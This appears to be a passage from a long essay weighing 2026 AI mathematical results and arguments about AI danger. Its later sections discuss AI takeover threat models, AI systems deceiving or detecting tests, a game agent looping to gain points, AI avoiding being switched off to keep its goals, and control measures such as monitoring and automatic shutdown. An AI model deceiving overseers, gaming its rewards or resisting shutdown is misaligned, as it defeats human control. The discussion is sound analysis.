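Here c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. An efficient method would need at most a fixed power of n, such as n³. The exponent in this formula grows with n, so its value eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

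Anthropic credited the discovery to an internal Claude model. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that, according to Anthropic's notes, no human mathematician had checked the proof, though a proof checker had.

For years the best-known plan for this problem was Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses advanced algebraic geometry. Fortnow found that Claude's proof uses essentially none. It adapts a tool from the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, and settles one by diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that no list can contain every infinite string of digits. Changing the first digit of the first string, the second digit of the second, and so on gives a new string that differs from every string on the list.

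OpenAI's proof looks similar. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs as a highly nontrivial compression step followed by diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". So the parts were old, but the field had mostly been trying other approaches. Two companies' systems arrived at much the same argument, so it was probably not a fluke of one run.

### The Riemann hypothesis

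Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below a given number. For one million, it gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the points where the zeta function equals zero. If the important zeros all lie on one line, as Riemann guessed, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the given number.

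Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The proof he announced on 20 November also covers a wider family of functions. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz said he thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

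The origin of the key idea is less clear. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields. In the Hindustan Times report, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement had combined many things people had toyed with but never put together. The new proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients".

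People have since made the argument much easier to follow. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, derives Riemann's statement from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that follow from published theorems. The remaining difficulty is the inequality. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central logic. A proof whose central logic is that short is more than a series of lucky steps, even if that logic was hard to see in Claude's version.

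### Record curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and similar constructions lead to infinitely many more solutions. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to reach all the others, and this curve has rank 1.

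In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28, and it took until 2024 to reach 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Their prompt, printed in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, mostly defines rank and asks for a curve with 30 independent points.

Claude still depended on people, because all the new record curves come from Elkies's technique of slicing a particular surface in the right way, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several other useful surfaces. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves, and only three have reached rank 32. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, one of the searchers, had half-expected weekly records from some unpublished method, but none came,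 and he sees no hint that anyone has such a method.

### How new were the ideas?

The curves needed no new idea, and the fluid results extended known research programmes. The VP ≠ VNP result combined old tools in a way experts had not anticipated. In at least one case, an AI system also seems to have invented the object on which a proof depends.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to do even slightly better than the standard approximation. Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing a message so that a few spot checks will reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes her calling it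 "alien craziness". She still suspects that a more natural code might work, but the code in OpenAI's proof is an invention even if she is right.

A few weeks earlier, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid had told The Straits Times that AI was not yet making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. The code looks like a counterexample, though Abouzaid may have meant something larger. Mathematicians distinguish solving a problem from building a theory, a set of concepts that explains why many statements are true and that others can use. Negative numbers were such an advance. James Maynard of Oxford said in November that it was too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof was theory-building.

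The best sign of theory-building so far is that several of OpenAI's late-November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) interprets this as AI creating general tools as well as solving single problems. That would be an advance, but the framework is days old, and tensors are not a new concept. It will prove to be a general tool if people and other systems find it useful on problems it was not made for.

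People can easily hold machines to a standard that few mathematicians meet. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) jokingly suggests that most mathematicians, like AI, merely combine known ideas and write them up badly.

### Do such proofs require understanding?

Understanding, in its least demanding sense, requires only reliable answers to new questions. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the system could not have produced one from memory. The shortcuts that spoil other tests don't help either, because one false step invalidates a proof. A system that writes millions of lines without a false step, and chooses lines that lead toward a proof, must represent a great deal about how the mathematics works.

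Some people reply that the checker deserves much of the credit. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this is old-fashioned software that follows its instructions literally, quite unlike a language model. In the Riemann case, Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel and used a second, independently written kernel to check everything the theorems depend on. A model that can find its own mistakes this way has a large advantage, both in training and in use.

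But a checker can only reject bad steps, not propose good ones. Lean had existed for more than a decade without anyone using it to settle these problems. OpenAI's system had its Navier–Stokes solution after 88 hours, then spent another 17 translating it into Lean. Lean seems to have helped more with confirming that proof than with finding it.

The more serious worry is that enough attempts can replace insight. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work. If each hour counts as one independent attempt, as with pass@k in the previous section, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the group succeeds 59% of the time. One agent working alone for a year has less than a 1% chance. More attempts can therefore make a very unlikely insight probable, but they help little when the chance per attempt is far smaller. If it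 is one in a trillion, the whole group has less than a one-in-a-million chance.

Suppose a proof requires 100 choices with ten options each. Blindly guessing 880,000 times would not cover every combination of just six of those choices. The other 94 must be right for some other reason, such as knowledge or judgement.

The agents did better than blind guessing partly because they could build on partial results. If someone could confirm each choice separately, 100 choices would take at most 1,000 tries. Lean can confirm that an intermediate statement is true, but not that it is useful, and most true statements don't help with the proof. Solving the Euler problem first gave the agents a useful intermediate result, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme had already settled many of the larger choices. Search therefore explains a good part of the September result. It explains nearly all of the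 record ranks, where ordinary programs could search through 10^19 candidates. It explains the VP ≠ VNP result less well, because the field's favourite plan called for a different approach.

Companies can also try a model on many problems and report only the ones it solves. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that OpenAI had probably tried many open Erdős problems until the model solved one, and that a mathematician had since used a public model to reproduce the result. The concern about selection is fair for obscure problems, because nobody hears about the model's failures on them. It matters little for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, because the Clay Mathematics Institute put them on its short list of prize problems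 in 2000.

### Can the author explain the proof?

A system might produce even a proof full of good choices without understanding it. Claude's ordinary-language description of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge declined to publish it. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on Unique Games almost impossible to read without AI help, and found that it included irrelevant citations and appealed to earlier work without explaining how the proof gets around known obstacles. If a student handed in such a paper, we would doubt that they understood the proof.

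The systems did better when people asked for an explanation. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction achieves, and it pieced together a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the same proof and got one. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems. So some of the bad writing came from systems that were working to finish a proof rather than explain it.

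The length of the Riemann proof is stronger evidence of a gap. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team shortened it by a factor of more than 200, from 17 million lines to about 76,000. People's first proofs are often clumsy too, but rarely to this degree. Claude could find a valid proof without recognising how much of it was unnecessary. This fits what has been seen inside smaller models, where sound mechanisms work alongside redundant ones.

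A proof that nobody understands also contributes less to mathematics. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof and compared the method to strip-mining. Holtz's six pages suggest that people can recover some of the missing understanding, though they had to do so afterwards.

### Beyond mathematics

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives one reason why models improved so quickly at mathematics: its answers are clearly right or wrong. Few sciences share this advantage. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* discusses an example from astronomy. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and critics answered that the stars should then shift in the sky. They do, but nobody measured the shift until 1838.

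Search also becomes much less powerful when each test is slow. If an experiment takes a week and a laboratory can run 100 at once, 880,000 attempts would take about 169 years, so a system would need to find good ideas in far fewer attempts.

Some of the skill that AI systems show in mathematics should carry over to science. Nobody can check at once whether an intermediate result in mathematics is worth pursuing, so the systems must have learned to judge what looks promising, and scientists need similar judgement. But there is evidence that AI is weaker at everyday work. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They said that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. The same model fell short of an employee's standard on office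 tasks that Epoch AI gave it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Which predictions failed?

Skeptical judgements about AI and mathematics in 2026 were reasonable when people made them but quickly went out of date. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls that assessment obsolete by May. In February Lauren Williams said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was not so good, at least for now, at creative leaps or at problems far from those already solved. As late as June, none of the four AI systems that took a test of ten unpublished research problems matched a top mathematician,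 according to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

Tao made a firmer forecast. In October he did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and thought it would take a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. He was wrong about the date by more than 23 years. He may still be right that the proof needed new mathematics. If so, Claude supplied some of it with Alpöge's help.

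The results also refute the general claims, discussed in earlier sections, that language models cannot deduce anything and that they are right only by chance. They seriously weaken the idea that training on human text confines a model to what people have already written, since nobody had written down the code in the Unique Games proof.

AI's mathematical discoveries have no bearing on Searle's argument, under which a machine could prove any theorem without understanding what its symbols mean. They also don't test Deutsch's claim that present systems won't produce new explanations of the physical world, or Constantin's claim that mastering that world requires contact with it. Byrnes predicted that a sealed group of models would not found new sciences in the equivalent of a century. OpenAI's agents did about a century of combined work, but on a problem that people had posed, with a strategy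 that people had begun.

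## Does success at finding patterns imply human-level intelligence and danger?

Proving theorems endangers nobody, and people who hold the doom view don't claim that it does. They expect the ability behind the proofs to spread to everything else people use intelligence for, including getting their way against opposition. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human thought is itself pattern-finding by a network, the brain.
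2. Larger artificial networks find more patterns.
3. General intelligence requires nothing further.
4. The process does not stop at the human level.
5. The resulting systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 concern scaling. The loss curves of 2026 make premise 2 hard to deny, so people who reject this part of the argument usually reject premise 3 or 4. For example, defenders of the fixed-representation view say that general intelligence also requires new concepts. Evidence about scaling doesn't directly support premise 1, which is about the brain, or premise 5, which is about motives.

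If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). But that is only the chance that danger arises in the way this argument describes, and some people who reject part of the argument expect danger to arise in another way.

### Is human thought pattern-finding?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends premise 1 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He relies on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Someone facing a tiger can predict what they will see and feel only if they know that tigers pounce, so a brain that learns to predict also learns about tigers. Alexander considers this process very close, though not identical, to training an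 AI to predict the next token.

He also thinks that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with the thinking it now does. Evolution shaped people to have children, but people don't do algebra by thinking about children. One of his examples is Claude predicting where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that it represents numbers, such as how many characters are already on the line, as positions on coiled curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves.

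Steven Byrnes thinks people do something quite different. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar without being taught one. A language model trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammar.

This is good evidence that brains don't learn mainly by imitation, but weaker evidence that they do more than find patterns. The children had to communicate with each other and could keep whatever worked, while a model predicting text on its own doesn't have to communicate with anyone. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded pairs of networks for picking out the same picture, and the networks developed shared signals, though nothing close to a full language.

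The argument looks strongest when readers switch from one meaning of "pattern" to another. If the word covers everything a brain can learn, including how to invent a language or win a war, premise 1 is easy to accept. But the evidence about scaling covers only some of those patterns, and premise 3 becomes a very large claim. If a pattern is a regularity in data that somebody has already collected, premise 1 is doubtful, because people also run experiments, set goals and make up explanations.

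It doesn't need premise 1, though. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both produce motion. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly define intelligence by what it does, which is predict events and steer them towards some outcome. On this definition, a machine could be more intelligent than people without thinking like them. The brain then matters mainly as proof that general intelligence is physically possible.

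### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The person who wrote it chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model reads 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict that 89 comes next. If it tries the primes in order, it reaches 89 on the 24th attempt.

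The difference becomes enormous with longer numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. A model that can't factor the product has to spread its guesses over about 10^297 primes, so its loss on the first factor is nearly 1,000 bits, compared with almost zero for a model that can. A model could therefore lower its loss by gaining an ability that the author of the list never had.

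Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor such numbers. The example only shows that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, and ordinary writing contains milder versions of the same problem. Scientists write up their results after the experiment, but a model has to guess the results from the description of the method. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the similar example of doctors' notes, in which a doctor can write down a test result without having foreseen it. Yudkowsky adds that predicting somebody's mistakes takes more skill than making them, so an actress who plays you and correctly guesses which errors you would make is less error-prone than you are.

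Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected that this compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. People don't do their own tasks perfectly either, and more intelligent people do them better. In the comments, he settled for the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to predict text perfectly.

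The weaker claim is true, and it refutes the idea that learning from human writing limits a model to human ability. But it doesn't show that training will get a model past that level. Rewarding a network for factoring doesn't give it a method for factoring, and cases like the list of primes are so rare that they barely affect the average loss.

Better prediction also doesn't automatically produce better work. A model that perfectly predicted a weak chess player's moves would play weak chess whenever it continued that player's games. Developers have to train the model further, with methods such as reinforcement learning, to get it to use what it knows to play well. One reader pointed out in 2024 that labs were already doing so much of this training that the limits of pure text prediction had little practical importance.

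### Does progress stop at the human level?

Chess programs didn't stop there, and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that language models needn't either, at least where a computer can check the answers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a harder test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, much of politics is random, and skilled people using simple tools already forecast it nearly as well as anyone could.

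Forecasting systems were close to the best people by the summer of 2026. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the top two places in a recent tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and a bot came third. He put the best systems at about 31 on the site's scale and top professionals at 36. With the bots gaining 0.9 points a month, they would draw level in about six months:

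(36 − 31) / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months

Alexander thinks it should be fairly clear within a year whether the bots keep improving past that point. If they stop, he says, perhaps there is something special about the human level. But they could also stop because the remaining uncertainty is chance. No one can predict a fair coin more than half the time, so we could infer nothing about a machine's limits elsewhere from its being stuck at 50%. We would therefore learn much more from a clear win for the bots than from a tie.

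Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has held up worse. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that both predictions are failing. The donation result doesn't strictly refute the persuasion prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance that people often give to charity voluntarily, so a donation isn't necessarily against the donor's interests. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that skilled human persuaders were already close to the limit.

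### Where would conflicting goals come from?

A network doesn't acquire a goal just by getting better at prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from how developers produce these systems. *Resources for Chapter 2*, another part of their supplement, describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the behaviour looks right, but nobody specifies what goals the system should have or can inspect it afterwards to see which goals it has. Evolution similarly selected people for having children, yet some people take vows of celibacy.

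As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, this school of thought also argues that most goals a very capable system might have would be easier to achieve with more energy and computing power. People need some of the same resources and could switch the system off, so they would be obstacles to its goals even if it did not want to harm them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could share our values, and even feel joy. In a passage from their book quoted by Huntington (2026), they say that a superintelligence might understand our sense of wonder, but that getting it to act on that understanding "doesn't come free". Their claim that everyone dies applies only to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Book Review*. Mowshowitz agrees with the claim if "probably" is added before "dies".

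The argument shows that good goals are not automatic, but not how hard they are to instil. Language models learn from text full of human values, and developers reward them for respecting those values, whereas evolution never rewarded anybody for wanting children as such. But rewarding behaviour that looks good may only teach a system to look good. Lawfare concludes that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The five premises don't address the second question. Even if all five are true, a system could have goals that conflict with ours and fail to achieve them.

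### If scaling is not enough

LeCun, Marcus and others think that language models will never become generally intelligent and that researchers need a new basic approach, or paradigm. Many people conclude that the danger is far away. Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that the new paradigm might arrive soon. He estimates how long it will take using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

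The formula follows from one assumption. Suppose the gap between two major advances lasts T years, and we are living at a random point in it. The fraction of the gap already behind us, U, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, t = UT, and the remaining wait is t(1 − U)/U. This is longer than s years whenever U is less than t/(t + s), so

P(wait > s) = t / (t + s)

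The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important advance is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance will arrive within three years. There is also a 25% chance that it will take more than 27 years.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance we start from. Alexander calculates the figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the same formula gives the other two rows.

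| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years |

Someone who thinks AI needs another idea as fundamental as the neural network can use the same formula and feel fairly safe for decades.

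The assumption that we live at a random point is also questionable. People tend to ask about new paradigms when the old one seems to be failing, which may or may not be when a replacement is near. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer network on Alexander's list, the formula would have given the same 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years. The next one came 34 years later. A wait at least that long had a 21% chance under the formula, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows how little the formula rules out.

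Lindy's law also uses only the most recent gap. Alexander lists roughly three comparable advances (multilayer networks, deep learning and the transformer) in the 70 years since the first neural networks. If such advances arrive at random, about once every 23 years on average, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/23), or 12%. That is half of Alexander's figure, but still too high to ignore.

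Alexander thinks the true wait is shorter than the formula suggests, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI systems will increasingly help them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite evidence against the first reason. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI researchers may be particularly bad at finding new paradigms. The mathematical results of 2026 make the second reason, help from AI systems, harder to dismiss.

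One new paradigm may not be enough. If two were needed, one after the other, and each had a 25% chance of taking three years or less, the chance of completing both within three years would be at most about 6%. A new method would also need time to mature. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, though Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

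Alexander's last argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He expects that if language models stop improving, the labs will spend a few confused months trying shelved ideas until one works, and scaling will then continue. Something like this happened in 2024, when the labs were disappointed by the returns from pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning. This is only one example, and the idea that worked added to language models rather than replacing them. But it undermines the inference that we have plenty of time because the current method will stall.

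### Danger from a different kind of AI

Byrnes rejects premise 3 for language models. He doesn't think any amount of data or reinforcement learning will bring them to superintelligence. He still expects superintelligence, probably in 5 to 25 years, from a method closer to how the brain learns.

Byrnes takes the human cortex as proof that such a method exists. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in our genome. Yet with no change to that design, people went from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found.

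His estimates of what happens once somebody finds it are extreme:

- Training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, perhaps a couple of weeks on ten high-end chips.
- Getting from a system that hardly anyone takes seriously to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
- That transition would last two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

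Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero. Language models reach a useful level quickly by copying people, while AlphaZero had to improve gradually, but the same process that brought it to the level of a skilled human player also took it well beyond. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence, and governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers trying to replace those models, and he considers those researchers' work the most dangerous.

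One reader replied that an early, inefficient version of the new method would come first. Developers would run it on huge computers and combine it with language models, so its effects would show up well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The reader also estimated that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. The reader's scenario seems more likely than Byrnes's, because companies have good reason to use a promising method before it is perfect. It would provide more warning, but perhaps only a year or two.

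Events have weakened one part of Byrnes's case. He wrote that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models. To show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. Claude and Alpöge proved it seventeen months later. Byrnes could answer that he set a different test, which was to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. But if language models can do research at this level, they may speed up the discovery of the new method he fears.

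### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Alexander's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares summarises the fear that something more intelligent than people might displace them, just as intelligence let people displace chimpanzees. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, and are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools, which now include AI.

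The answer explains why people today are more powerful than people 50,000 years ago, but not why chimpanzees never built up comparable technology, which is what the comparison is about. The answer also assumes that AI will remain one of our tools.

They give two reasons to think it will. One is that new technology spreads slowly. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise how people worked. The other is that organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Companies can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and install devices that stop it automatically.

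These are sensible measures, and the argument about early tests holds up well for a machine that follows orders too literally, but less well for one that can detect when people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a system's internals. But so far researchers have fully explained only tiny networks.

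Slow adoption offers no protection against an attacker or a misaligned system acting on its own, because neither has to wait for organisations to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point about attackers in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay. Their case for safety rests instead on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on making society more resilient.

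They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving a risk less priority because it is speculative. The example supports the objection, since uncertainty was the reason astronomers kept watching the asteroid. But the astronomers also knew that a few more measurements would settle the question years before any impact, and nobody knows whether the question about AI can be settled before any harm occurs.

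### Harm without understanding

Software doesn't need to understand anything to cause harm. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled an estimated tenth of the machines then on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part.

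They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

Unlike the sepsis tool, which did harm because it was worse than it looked, Morris's program did harm because it was good at one thing. Better understanding would have helped the sepsis tool, but it might have made Morris's program harder to stop. Game-playing agents can also become good at pursuing the wrong goal. One learned to sail a racing boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That is probably true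 of an agent that can only go in circles, but less so of one that can also write programs and persuade people.

Two papers from 2026 argue that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes levels of control, and notes that losing it at a minor level doesn't have to mean losing it at a more important one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares AI's capabilities with society's ability to monitor, restrain and interrupt it:

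G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Nobody can measure either quantity, so the formula is only a way of organising the problem. But it shows that the gap can widen without any advance in AI, for example if a company uses the same model for more important decisions or removes the people who checked its work.

Defeating humanity as a whole would take much more, because opponents deliberately change the conditions that a heuristic relies on. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. It found that KataGo often failed to notice when its stones, arranged in a large ring, were being surrounded, a danger that any reasonably good human player would have seen. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

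A system trying to overpower people would therefore need to be reliable in situations they had designed to confuse it. That requires understanding in the least demanding sense, and probably an internal model of what people will do next. Gaps like KataGo's could give people a way to win. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's gaps by playing against it repeatedly, and people fighting a hostile system might not have that opportunity.
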